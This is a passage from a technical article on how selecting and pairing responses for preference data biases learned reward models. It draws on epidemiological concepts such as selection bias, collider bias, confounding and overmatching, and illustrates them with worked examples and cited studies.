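up to a constant for each prompt. Fithian and Hastie derive the same shift in the log-odds for ordinary logistic regression, and point out that it holds when the selection probabilities vary with the features. The extension to reward models is an inference, and it assumes that the pipeline draws the chosen and rejected responses independently from those it keeps.

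For example, suppose a developer drops half of the long correct responses to save on training costs, but keeps all the incorrect ones. Every remaining label is still correct, but for long responses s(1, x, y) is 0.5 and s(0, x, y) is 1, so their scores change by log 0.5, or about −0.69. If length had no relation to correctness in the pool, the reward model would give a short response a 0.67 probability of beating a long one. If long responses had twice the odds of being correct, the reward model would learn no preference for either length.

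Dropping half of the long wrong answers as well would remove the bias, because the two logarithms would cancel. A filter can discard many responses without distorting the scores, as long as it treats right and wrong responses alike. If a selection probability of zero leaves a feature only in rejected responses, the formula gives that feature an infinite penalty. If the pipeline never keeps responses of some kind, the pairs contain no information about them and the reward model has to extrapolate.

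Epidemiologists meet this problem when healthy people decline to serve as controls. Aigner, Grittner and Becher (2018), in *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies*, give an example that could describe smoking, stroke and schooling. The true odds ratio between smoking and stroke is 2.25. People with less schooling smoke more, and only 20 percent of them agree to serve as controls, compared with 80 percent of everyone else. The controls therefore include too few smokers, and the estimated odds ratio rises to 2.70. If smoking itself had determined participation at those rates, the formula implies an estimate of 9. A pipeline can introduce the milder, indirect bias without measuring the feature concerned. For example, a rule that prefers right answers with high quality scores also selects for length if the scorer tends to rate long answers higher.

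Some pipelines filter whole pairs instead of single responses. If t(y₁, y₂) is the probability of keeping a pair in which y₁ is chosen and y₂ rejected, filtering shifts the log-odds that y₁ is the chosen response by log t(y₁, y₂) − log t(y₂, y₁). The shift is zero when the probability of keeping a pair doesn't depend on which response was chosen. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes such a filter, which ranks synthetic pairs by the average score an existing reward model gave the two responses, then keeps the top 30 percent in mathematics and in coding and the top 10 percent elsewhere. The average is the same in either order, so this step changes which prompts and responses the new reward model is trained on but doesn't shift the log-odds within a pair.

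The same holds for any method that selects pairs before anyone labels them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested such methods for DPO on freshly sampled responses, varying the judge and the selection method while holding the prompts, starting model and training budget fixed. Improving on random selection proved difficult. Selecting pairs can at best make the data more informative, and doing so after labelling can also make the data misleading.

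### What common pairing rules add to the score

The formula can be used to compare pairing rules before training. The table assumes a prompt with four right and four wrong responses. F is the share of responses with the same label that are shorter, or that an existing reward model scores lower. For the rules that use a score, the table also assumes that a response has the same percentile among right responses as among wrong ones. The figures were calculated from the formula, not measured on trained models.

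| Chosen response | Rejected response | Added to the learned score | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random right | Random wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest right | Random wrong | 3 log(1 − F) | −0.3 | −2.1 | −6.9 |
| Highest-scoring right | Lowest-scoring wrong | 3 log F − 3 log(1 − F) | −6.6 | 0 | +6.6 |
| Random right | Highest-scoring wrong | −3 log F | +6.9 | +2.1 | +0.3 |

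The effect is simplest to work out when the rule selects the shortest right response. A response is the shortest of four right ones only if the other three are longer, which has probability (1 − F)³, where F is the fraction of right responses shorter than it. A response at the 90th percentile of length therefore loses 6.6 points relative to one at the 10th, far more than the 0.69 in the earlier example. The exponent is the number of right responses minus one, so the penalty for length is strongest on easy prompts and disappears when only one response is right. A developer may want shorter answers, but probably doesn't want the strength of that preference to depend on how many other right answers the model happened to write.

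Pairing the highest-scoring right answer with the lowest-scoring wrong one copies the existing reward model's preferences into the new one. If the existing model scores bulleted lists higher, lists will be more common among the chosen responses and rarer among the rejected ones, even if they have nothing to do with correctness. Sampling more responses strengthens this effect.

The rule in the last row, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* uses, has the opposite effect, because the new model learns to give lower scores to whatever the old model scored highly. This is useful where the old model overrated answers for their confident tone, but the new model will also underrate careful working that the old model scored correctly.

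Fithian and Hastie use this effect deliberately. They first fit a rough pilot model, then keep each data point with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. If the pilot gives a response a 90 percent chance of being right, they keep it with probability 0.1 if it is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. The selection term is then exactly minus the pilot's log-odds, so a new model fitted to the sample learns only what the pilot missed. Adding the pilot's log-odds back gives the full estimate. Picking the highest-scoring wrong answer is a cruder version of this method, and a developer who uses the new reward model alone leaves out the step of adding the pilot's log-odds back.

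In practice, a reward model would not reproduce the numbers in the table exactly. It may not be able to infer the old model's score from the text, and regularisation or early stopping limits how far scores can spread. The directions should still hold, and the bias should still grow with the number of responses to choose from.

Many published comparisons of pairing rules rank responses with a reward model, rather than labeling them right or wrong, and call the higher-scoring response in each pair the chosen one. The policy can learn only the reward model's ranking from these pairs, and the pairing rule determines which part of that ranking it is trained on. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of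 it. Pairing these seven in every possible way gave 21 datasets. The study trained four models with DPO on each dataset and measured how often the resulting policies beat a reference model on 805 instructions, after adjusting for length.

Pairing the best response with the worst was a poor choice. With the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, it gave a win rate of 43.1 percent, compared with 48.1 percent when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean. Pairs with close scores did worst, with a win rate of 25.9 percent when the rejected response was two standard deviations above the mean. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 and kept pairing best with worst, results fluctuated or declined.

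The best-against-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting. The loss may have been low because the worst of 200 responses often has a gross flaw, such as breaking off halfway, that a model can recognise without learning much about quality. This fits the formula's prediction that extreme selection makes pairs easy to separate by features specific to the selected responses. The experiment cannot confirm this mechanism, because it evaluated the trained policies without testing what they had learned about any particular feature. The best selection rule for general instructions may also differ from the best one for mathematics problems with right and wrong answers.

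*DCRM* (2025) proposes choosing the best pair from all possible pairs of responses in the pool, using a measure of pair quality, instead of always pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The measure favours a large score difference between otherwise similar texts. Filtering on similarity alone would not bias the comparison in either direction, because how much two texts differ is the same in either order, but selecting for a large score difference still favours whatever the scorer rates highly.

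Turning scores into pairs also discards the size of the difference between them. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compared methods that used the same reward model's scores in different forms. The reward model had been trained to resist favouring long answers. DPO and a variant called SimPO used only which of two responses scored higher, and their policies still came to associate length with reward. This happened much less with two other methods, one trained on the scores of single responses and the other on the difference between two scores. The
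 second of these also uses pairs, so discarding the size of the difference seems a better explanation than pairing itself. Matrenok and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and their comparison changed the training method along with the data.

### Chosen and rejected responses from different sources

Some datasets take the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another. Let π_A(y|x) and π_B(y|x) be the probabilities that the two models write response y. If the chosen response is a random right answer from model A and the rejected one a random wrong answer from model B, the reward model learns

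r(x, y) + log π_A(y|x) − log π_B(y|x),

again up to a constant for each prompt. The last two terms measure how much more typical the response is of model A, so the reward model becomes partly a detector of authorship. If model A opens its answers with a certain phrase ten times as often as model B, regardless of whether they are right, the phrase gains log 10, or 2.3 points. In the recipe of Pang and colleagues, this affects the GSM8K problems the model never solved, where every chosen solution is human-written and every rejected one comes from the model.

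*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) compares two ways of labeling responses from a strong teacher model and from the student being trained. Under the full pairing rule, a rating decided which response was chosen, so a student's response could win. Always marking the teacher's response as chosen instead lowered the trained student's length-adjusted win rate by 8.7 points against GPT-4o and by 19.2 points against an older version of GPT-4.

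A third rule kept only the pairs in which the rating confirmed that the teacher's response was better. Policies trained on these pairs still scored 5.9 and 9.3 points lower than with the full rule, so correcting the labels removed only part of the damage. The chosen response was always the teacher's, which meant a policy could satisfy the training objective by imitating the teacher's style. The result is less clear without the adjustment for length. Keeping only confirmed pairs still did 3 to 4 points worse than the full rule, but always choosing the teacher did as well as the full rule or better.

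The most extreme case comes from a widely used preference dataset published by Skywork. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in one subset, which makes up about 30 percent of the data and is mostly mathematics and code, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that chat software uses to separate turns of a conversation. The chosen responses never contained the marker and were typically a single turn, while the rejected ones typically ran over several. Both differences may have the same cause, since a model that fails to stop after its answer and continues into an imaginary next turn would produce them.

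Here the probability that a chosen response contains the marker is zero, so the formula gives the marker an infinite penalty. The penalty itself might do little damage, because a properly configured policy will rarely write the marker. The lost training signal is probably a bigger problem. Once the marker has created a ten-point gap between the two scores, the loss on the pair is about 0.00005 and the pair has almost no further influence on training. The reward model could then learn next to nothing about mathematics or code from thousands of mathematics and coding pairs, even though its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same subset would look excellent.

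Chen and colleagues removed the whole subset before training. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes the same flaw and also excludes the subset. The dataset is still used, for example by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), who in *Patterning in Practice* trained their baseline reward model on version 0.2, the version from which Chen and colleagues had removed the subset. A classifier given only superficial features, such as markers, length and number of turns, should not be able to tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly, so testing one would catch a flaw like this.

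### Sound reasoning and lucky shortcuts

Selecting by outcome can also create an association between two features that were unrelated in the pool, if both features cause the outcome. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two causal arrows collide at the outcome. Aigner and colleagues cite work showing that the many named forms of selection bias all involve selecting on a common effect.

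A right answer can come from sound reasoning or from a lucky shortcut, such as guessing a round number. Suppose that of 100 responses to a prompt, 40 use sound reasoning and 30 use a shortcut, including 12 that use both, and that either route gives the right answer. Sound reasoning and the shortcut are unrelated in this pool, since 40 percent of responses use sound reasoning whether or not they use the shortcut. Among the 58 right answers, all 28 without the shortcut use sound reasoning, because nothing else could have made them right, while only 12 of the 30 with the shortcut do. Selecting only right answers therefore makes the shortcut associated with poor reasoning.

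This association does not by itself bias a reward model trained on right-wrong pairs. The model predicts the label from the features, and selecting by label preserves the odds ratios between them. The problem arises in steps that use only the right answers. If a pipeline picks one of the 58 right answers at random, the chance that its reasoning is unsound is 31 percent. If it picks the shortest and the shortcut answers are shorter, the chance rises to 60 percent. Pang and colleagues' loss also includes such a step, because its extra term raises the likelihood of the chosen response without comparing it with anything.

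The proportion of lucky answers should be higher on hard prompts, where sound reasoning seldom succeeds. Rao and colleagues grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before one passed the automatic check, and asked human experts to re-evaluate answers that had passed. The experts rejected 28 percent when the model needed two attempts, 35 percent when it needed three or four, and 49 percent when it needed five to eight. Rejections by two language models used as judges followed the same trend but were far fewer, at most 24 percent.

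This may help explain why more data did not help in Rao and colleagues' experiments. Increasing the number of pairs from 5,246 to 16,241 lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 21.7 to 20.7 percent. They attribute the decline to lucky guesses, but also argue that rarely sampled solutions require larger, less stable changes to the policy, even when the solutions are sound. The one-point drop is two to three times the reported variation in each average, but the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

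Pan and Pan (October 2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, directly measured how keeping only correct answers changes an estimate. They studied the evaluation of written reasoning, not the training of reward models. Researchers often test whether a model's answer depends on its stated steps by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Some do this only for questions the model originally answered correctly.

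Let C be 1 if the original answer is right, and A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit. The proportion of responses with A = 1 is E[A] over all responses and E[AC]/E[C] over the right ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any feature A of a response, whatever the reason A and C are related. Among the wrong responses, the shift is −Cov(A, C)/P(C = 0). A feature's average among the chosen responses in a preference dataset therefore differs from its average in the pool, unless the feature is uncorrelated with correctness.

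Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones, so a program could compute the correct answer before and after an edit. The model attempted the original and edited versions separately. This made A observable even when the original answer was wrong, which is seldom possible with ordinary text. In the main run, GLM-5.3 attempted 1,000 problems, with the following results.

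| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed correctly after the edit | 299 | 208 |
| Answer did not change correctly | 216 | 277 |

The answer changed correctly 50.7 percent of the time over all problems and 58.1 percent of the time over those originally answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models also had positive gaps, of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero.

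Such a gap could come from collider bias or from difficulty, since a model is more likely to solve both versions of an easy problem. GLM-5.3 was right on 75 percent of problems with one editable operation and responded correctly to the edit on 92 percent. With eight operations, the figures were 36 and 41 percent. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43 percent of the gap, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. Their detector found no use of shortcuts in these runs, so the experiment did not test the collider explanation. In a simulation with shortcuts, keeping only right answers could make a model that relied on its reasoning 45 percent of the time appear to do so more often than one that relied on it 70 percent of the time.

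Matching preference pairs on the prompt controls for differences in difficulty between prompts, but it does not separate sound reasoning from shortcuts, because both can occur among responses to the same prompt.

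## Features that accompany right answers without making them right

A pipeline that selects responses only by their label reproduces the associations in the response pool, including misleading ones. If hard questions get longer answers and more wrong ones, length will be associated with wrong answers across the pool even if it makes no answer worse. Difficulty confounds the two. This does little harm as long as a reward model only predicts labels in the same pool, but optimizing a policy against the reward model changes the features themselves. Learning to write shorter answers won't make the policy more accurate, because the questions are just as hard.

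### Easy prompts, hard prompts and length

In an invented pool, half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, the policy is right 90 percent of the time and 20 percent of its answers are long. On hard prompts, it is right 20 percent of the time and 80 percent of its answers are long. Length has no effect on correctness within either group. The counts for every 200 responses are as follows.

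| | Long, right | Long, wrong | Short, right | Short, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 18 | 2 | 72 | 8 |
| Hard prompts | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| All prompts | 34 | 66 | 76 | 24 |

Over all prompts, long answers are right 34 percent of the time and short ones 76 percent, an odds ratio of 0.16. If a pipeline pairs a random right answer with a random wrong one from anywhere in the pool, the chosen answer is long and the rejected one short in 8 percent of pairs, and the reverse is true in 51 percent. A reward model with length as its only input would learn the same odds ratio and score long answers 1.8 points lower than short ones. If the pipeline instead pairs answers to the same prompt, each kind makes up 16 percent of pairs. The odds ratio is then 1, and the model correctly gives length no weight.

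Real pools show a similar pattern. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses per question from two small reasoning models. On the MATH competition problems, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens (word fragments) and right ones fewer than 3,000. The correlation between length and accuracy across questions was about −0.7. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also finds that wrong responses are longer, in responses pooled from six mathematics benchmarks, and recommends length as a practical sign of a failed response. This can work whatever causes the pattern, because it uses length only to predict failure.

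Among responses to the same question, the relationship between length and accuracy is weaker and not linear. Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten responses by length. Accuracy peaked at the shortest, second-shortest or fourth-shortest response, depending on the model and dataset. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also finds that shorter answers to the same question tend to be more accurate. Its results show that pooling questions can hide a relationship as well as create one. Claude 3.7's accuracy on a set of science questions was unrelated to length overall, but related to it among the hard graduate-level questions.

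*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares each response's length with the lengths of correct responses to the same question. Accuracy hardly varied with length on the easy questions or the hardest ones. On questions the model could sometimes solve, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response and fell as responses got shorter or longer than that. Pairing within prompts should remove the part of the association between length and correctness that comes from question difficulty. Some association will usually remain, because most pairs come from the questions the model could sometimes solve.

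### Why matching alone does not remove confounding

Pairing alone does not solve the problem. The full counts for Pearce's hypothetical population, in which the true odds ratio is 2 at every age, show why. The table includes the controls a study would obtain by matching on age.

| | Cases, exposed | Cases, unexposed | Healthy population, exposed | Healthy population, unexposed | Matched controls, exposed | Matched controls, unexposed |
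|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 10 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 72 | 18 |
| Old | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 60 | 240 |
| All | 180 | 210 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 132 | 258 |

Ignoring age in the whole population gives an odds ratio of 0.86, so the exposure looks slightly protective. The cases are mostly old, and old people are less often exposed, which hides the harm. Adjusting for age gives the true value, 2.00. Matching lowers the share of controls who are exposed from half to about a third, because most of them are now old. The odds ratio that ignores age rises to 1.68, which is still too low, while adjusting for age or comparing within pairs (96/48) still gives 2.00.

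Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, explain the result by tracing the paths that connect exposure and disease. In the population, age creates a misleading path because it affects both. Matching leaves that path in place and adds a second one, because selection into the study now depends on both age and disease, which creates a new association between them among the people selected. Adjusting for age blocks both paths. In a prospective study, matching exposed and unexposed people can prevent confounding, but in a case-control study its purpose is precision. The gain in Pearce's example is small, with the 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio running from 1.38 to 2.89 without matching and from 1.42 to 2.81 with it.

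The error can be much larger when the match is close. Pearce imagines a study of poverty and death that uses a living sibling as the control for each person who died. Poverty runs in families, so the dead and the living would be about equally poor, and an analysis that ignored family would find little association. Similarly, if a prompt largely determines the length of its responses, an analysis that ignored the prompt could find little association between length and correctness.

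### How the loss function respects the match

The Bradley-Terry loss automatically adjusts for prompt difficulty on same-prompt pairs because the prompt term cancels, whereas a pointwise classifier has to learn the difficulty of each prompt.

When a feature has no effect, the two misleading paths cancel exactly after matching, and a classifier that doesn't use the prompt still gives an odds ratio of 1 on balanced pairs. Suppose instead that in the easy-and-hard example, a long answer has twice the odds of being right as a short one on every prompt. The pass rates stay at 90 and 20 percent, and long answers still make up a fifth of the wrong answers to easy prompts and four-fifths of the wrong answers to hard ones. The table shows what a reward model whose only input is length would learn from same-prompt pairs, half from easy prompts and half from hard ones.

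| Training data | Loss | Learned odds ratio (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | Pointwise | 0.28 |
| Pairs from different prompts | Bradley-Terry | 0.28 |
| Pairs from the same prompt | Pointwise | 1.57 |
| Pairs from the same prompt | Bradley-Terry | 2.00 |

In the first two rows, the model learns to penalize a feature that helps on every prompt. On hard prompts, long answers are right 22 percent of the time and short ones 12 percent, so a best-of-N system using this model would choose the worse answers.

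Real classifiers take the prompt as input, and one that perfectly distinguished easy prompts from hard ones would recover the correct value of 2. Imperfect classification of difficulty helps surprisingly little. If the classifier is right about difficulty 80 percent of the time, the odds ratio for length in the whole pool is 0.38 among prompts that look easy and 0.41 among those that look hard. At 95 percent accuracy the figures are 0.85 and 0.92, still below 1 and so in the wrong direction. The example is severe because difficulty strongly affects both length and correctness, but in Su and colleagues' data, prompts that were always solved also differed greatly in length from those that were never solved.

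### Causes that vary between responses to one prompt

Pairing within prompts controls only for factors the two responses share, so any factor that differs between them and affects both a feature and correctness remains a confounder, whichever loss the developer uses.

One such cause is the model that wrote the response. In a hypothetical pool, two models each write half the responses to every prompt. The stronger model is right 80 percent of the time and uses headings in 70 percent of its answers. The weaker one is right 30 percent of the time and uses headings in 20 percent. Headings don't affect either model's accuracy. Random right-wrong pairs from this pool still give headings an odds ratio of 2.9, so a reward model would add about one point for them. This happens even when both models supply chosen and rejected responses, because the stronger model's higher accuracy makes it more common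 among the right answers. Pairing only responses by the same model would bring the odds ratio back to 1, though matching on further features has its own drawbacks.

A single model also changes as it trains. Zhu and colleagues collected their coding solutions from a policy during reinforcement learning. If a pair combines solutions from different stages of such a run, any habit the policy picked up between them will tend to accompany correct code, even if the habit has nothing to do with the improvement. Mixing sampling temperatures in a pool can have a similar effect. Higher temperatures produce both more unusual wording and more mistakes, so unusual wording will accompany wrong answers.

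Some features accompany right answers because of what happens while the model is writing. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* finds that the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicts errors more consistently than length does. A wrong turn lengthens a response and makes a wrong answer more likely, so length is partly a proxy for wrong turns. If a reward model penalizes length, a policy could raise its reward by cutting useful steps instead of wrong turns.

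A limit on response length cuts off long responses before they reach an answer, and the checker marks them wrong. Length does cause the failure here, but only under that limit. Su and colleagues capped their samples at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong responses on MATH averaged over 6,000, so many of them probably reached the cap. For about 5 percent of questions with one model and 10 percent with the other, the longest of the ten responses was wrong and the second-longest was right. They list the token limit and errors introduced by further reasoning as possible reasons. A reward model trained on such pairs might keep penalizing length after a developer raised the limit.

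Su and colleagues also changed length directly by training the models to prefer the shorter of two responses to a question, regardless of which was right. In tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens, responses became roughly 30 to 60 percent shorter, and accuracy fluctuated without falling significantly. If length itself had caused most of the errors, accuracy should have risen clearly. This suggests that much of the association between length and errors has other causes, although training may shorten responses in ways that differ from the natural variation between long and short samples.

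### What a causal interpretation requires

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out when preference data can show what would happen if a response were different. They treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the labeller's verdict as the outcome. Three assumptions together are sufficient:

- Consistency means that the recorded verdict is the one the labeller would give if assigned those texts.
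- Unconfoundedness means that the texts a labeller receives are unrelated to how that labeller would judge any given texts.
- Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness fails if people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for instance, ask more technical questions and also prefer more technical answers. An answer checker's verdict on a text doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, so outcome labels largely avoid this problem. Positivity is harder to satisfy because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume instead that a limited set of features determines the reward and that every combination of those features can appear. They consider pairs that exist before anyone judges them, but the requirement on features should apply equally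 to outcome-based pairs. If every right answer in the pool has headings and no wrong one does, no loss function can separate the effect of headings from that of sound reasoning.

Strong correlations cause trouble well before that point. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used responses rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the first rating plus three quarters of the second. They built training sets in which the differences between the two responses on these ratings had correlations from 0 to 0.9. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent on new pairs with the same correlation, but from 64.5 to 57.8 percent on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

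This happens because few training pairs force the model to distinguish the two features. If the within-pair differences in the features follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which the features point in opposite directions is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50 percent when ρ is 0 but only 14 percent when ρ is 0.9. Matching the responses in each pair on the prompt did not prevent the problem, and ordinary held-out accuracy would not have revealed it. The difficulty is not confined to artificial cases, since the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset.

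Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main case study concerns confounding by the labeller's objective. They used a well-known dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on a different type of prompt. An extended version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations let them vary how often the objective matched the prompt type. They gave every reward model the objective as an input and tested it on mismatched examples, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt designed to elicit harmful behaviour.

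| Share of training examples in which objective and prompt type match | Basic model | Separate output for each objective | Separate outputs with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Adversarial training here penalizes internal features that let a second network guess the objective. It helped when a tenth of the training examples were mismatched. When none were, it did not help, and all three models came close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. An outcome-based dataset could have a similar gap if strict unit tests label all its code and a lenient judge labels all its essays. Each pair would be fair, because both members would face the same standard, but the pairs would contain no evidence about how strict testing applies to essays.

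### The case for comparing across prompts

Same-prompt pairing also has critics. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of their paper on the Bradley-Terry model, finds no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt. A reward model scores a prompt and response together, so the mathematics allows comparisons between answers to different questions.

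Sun and colleagues argue that pairing responses to different prompts reduces labelling errors. They assume that an annotator is more likely to identify the better response when the two differ more in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more because average quality varies between prompts. In one version of their model, annotators label 67 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. This rises to 73 percent for pairs from different prompts if average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies within them. They prove that the improvement holds for a broad class of quality distributions.

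The experiments used six language models and two preference datasets, with an existing reward model plus added noise as the annotator. With 40,000 labelled pairs, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons chose better responses in best-of-N selection than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. A further experiment suggests that the advantage depends on how close in quality the same-prompt responses are. When the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, the reward models trained on them often failed to improve selection at all, and comparing across prompts helped substantially. When the pairs consisted of the best and worst of the ten, comparing across prompts helped much less, though it did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones.

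These results are hard to apply to outcome-based pairs. A checker labels each response separately, so its error rate doesn't depend on which responses the pipeline later pairs. Each pair also contains one right and one wrong answer, which makes these pairs more like the best-and-worst pairs, where the benefit was small. In the easy-and-hard pool, 73 percent of random cross-prompt pairs would pair a right answer to an easy prompt with a wrong answer to a hard one. Most of the data would therefore train the reward model to recognize easy questions. With the doubled odds for long answers, the model would learn an odds ratio of 0.28 instead of 2 unless it could judge difficulty very accurately.

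Sun and colleagues' experiments show that this danger need not dominate in practice. Their reward models used numerical representations of the prompt and response together, which may have let the models account for differences between prompts. However, their bound on the error in the estimated rewards grows as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1, so they advise comparing responses with fairly similar rewards.

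For outcome data, cross-prompt pairs share the advantages of a pointwise classifier trained on the whole pool. They can use prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and they carry information about how likely an answer is to be right. But a model trained on them, like the classifier, also has to estimate how difficult each prompt is.

### Reward models that score the response alone

Same-prompt pairs protect against confounding by difficulty, but a reward model trained on them can still score responses without using the prompt. Most responses appear in the data with only one prompt, so the model can reduce the loss by widening the gap between the two responses regardless of the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They took chosen and rejected responses from two datasets used to train an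 8-billion-parameter reward model and rescored them under prompts chosen at random from the same data. The score gaps stayed centred near their original values. Under a random prompt both responses are usually irrelevant, and for a mathematics problem both would be wrong, so the gap should have been near zero if the scores reflected correctness.

Mao and colleagues divide the gap into a part that depends only on the responses and a part that also depends on the prompt. They find the first part by searching for the number that, when subtracted from the gap, leaves the model with no preference on average across the prompts that could have produced the two responses. They train first on pairs for which this number is small. In one test, the chosen response was the longer one in 80 percent of pairs. Ordinary training quickly produced a preference for length regardless of the prompt, while the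 modified training raised average accuracy on a general benchmark from 50.6 to 55.8 percent.

Another test added pairs whose prompts asked for a very long or very short response, with the preference reversed to match. A model that used the instruction could have learned both sets of pairs without conflict. But ordinary training lowered benchmark accuracy from 52.0 to 46.4 percent, and the modified method nearly eliminated the drop.

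A response can contain evidence of its own errors, so a gap that survives a change of prompt does not prove that the model relies on spurious features. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct. Using one to choose among 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4 to 66.5 percent. When the question was deleted from the reward model's input, accuracy was 66.1 percent. Solutions often restate the problem, so a model can detect contradictions and arithmetic slips without seeing the question. Replacing the question with another one, or changing its numbers, altered the scores more than deleting it did, which suggests that these models compare the solution with the question when they have one.

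Training on same-prompt pairs prevents confounding by difficulty even if the reward model ignores the prompt. The reward model in the earlier table took only length as input and still learned the correct odds ratio of 2. But such a model cannot learn how a feature's relation to correctness depends on the question. In the extreme case, the answer "12" is right for one prompt and wrong for another, and a model that scores only the response must give it the same score both times.

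## Pairs that are too alike

Pairing responses to the same prompt keeps prompt difficulty from distorting the comparison. A developer could also require that paired responses come from the same model, have the same length or share most of their text. Each restriction removes another possible confounder, but it also removes differences a reward model could have learned from. Epidemiologists use the term "overmatching" for matching that does more harm than good. It can make an estimate less precise, bias it, or take effort that would have been better used to collect more data.

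### When pairs agree on the exposure

Only pairs that differ on a feature contribute to its estimated odds ratio. *Case–control matching* (Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland, 2018) gives the example of using siblings as controls in a study of diet. Siblings share many genes and a childhood home, which helps control for confounders that are hard to measure. But they may eat so similarly that the study cannot estimate the effect of diet precisely.

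If half of all responses have a feature that is unrelated to correctness, about 5,000 of 10,000 random right-wrong pairs differ on it, and the standard error of its log odds ratio is 0.028. If further matching makes the two responses agree on the feature 95 percent of the time, only 500 pairs differ and the standard error rises to 0.089. The 10,000 matched pairs then estimate this log odds ratio about as precisely as 1,000 random pairs would.

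Mansournia and colleagues point out that the estimate also tends to exaggerate the effect when very few pairs differ. If five pairs differ and the true odds ratio is 2, there is a 13 percent chance that the exposed member is the case in all five, which makes the estimate infinite. A reward model could likewise put a large weight on a phrase that differs in only a few pairs, although regularisation and early stopping would limit this.

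Marsh, Hutton and Binks (2002), in *Removal of radiation dose response effects*, describe a study in which matching seems to have hidden a hazard. Earlier cohort studies, which followed a whole workforce over time, had found that leukaemia risk rose with cumulative radiation dose among workers at British Nuclear Fuels. To clarify this result, Marsh and colleagues ran a matched case-control study of workers at the company's Sellafield reprocessing plant. Their fitted models contradicted the cohort findings. After examining how the matching factors related to dose, they suggested overmatching as a cause.

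The missed effect may have been large. McGeoghegan and Binks, in *Leukaemia and low dose radiation*, analysed the same company's workers as a cohort, with data up to 1995. Their estimate for Sellafield's radiation workers implies that a dose of 100 millisieverts raises the leukaemia death rate by 80 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 15 to 295 percent. The estimate excludes one type of leukaemia that radiation is not thought to cause.

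Matching on the date a worker joined the company would remove much of the contrast in dose. Annual doses fell over the decades, so people who joined at the same time and stayed equally long would tend to accumulate similar doses. McGeoghegan and Binks found no significant difference in death rates by year of joining, which makes that year a poor candidate for matching. They matched their own cases and controls on sex, site, date of birth and whether the job was industrial, but not on the date of joining.

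Marsh and colleagues warn that overmatching can cause bias. Radiation cannot change when somebody was hired, though, so matching on joining date should mainly reduce precision if the analysis compares workers within matched sets. But McGeoghegan and Binks counted only 58 leukaemia deaths among radiation workers at four plants over half a century, and with so few deaths, an imprecise estimate can easily come out near zero or even negative.

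### Matching on a result of the exposure

Bias arises when investigators match on something the exposure affects. Mansournia and colleagues describe a study of deaths before birth in which the control for each death is the next surviving baby born at the same hospital. Problems during pregnancy, including the exposure under study, may influence which hospital a woman chooses, and the hospital influences the baby's chance of survival. Part of the exposure's effect therefore comes from the choice of hospital. Comparing babies only within hospitals removes that part, so the study cannot estimate the total effect.

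Adjusting for the hospital does not help, because the matching has already adjusted for it. Investigators could undo the matching by reweighting if they knew how many births each hospital had on each date, but Mansournia and colleagues note that such records are often unreliable or unavailable.

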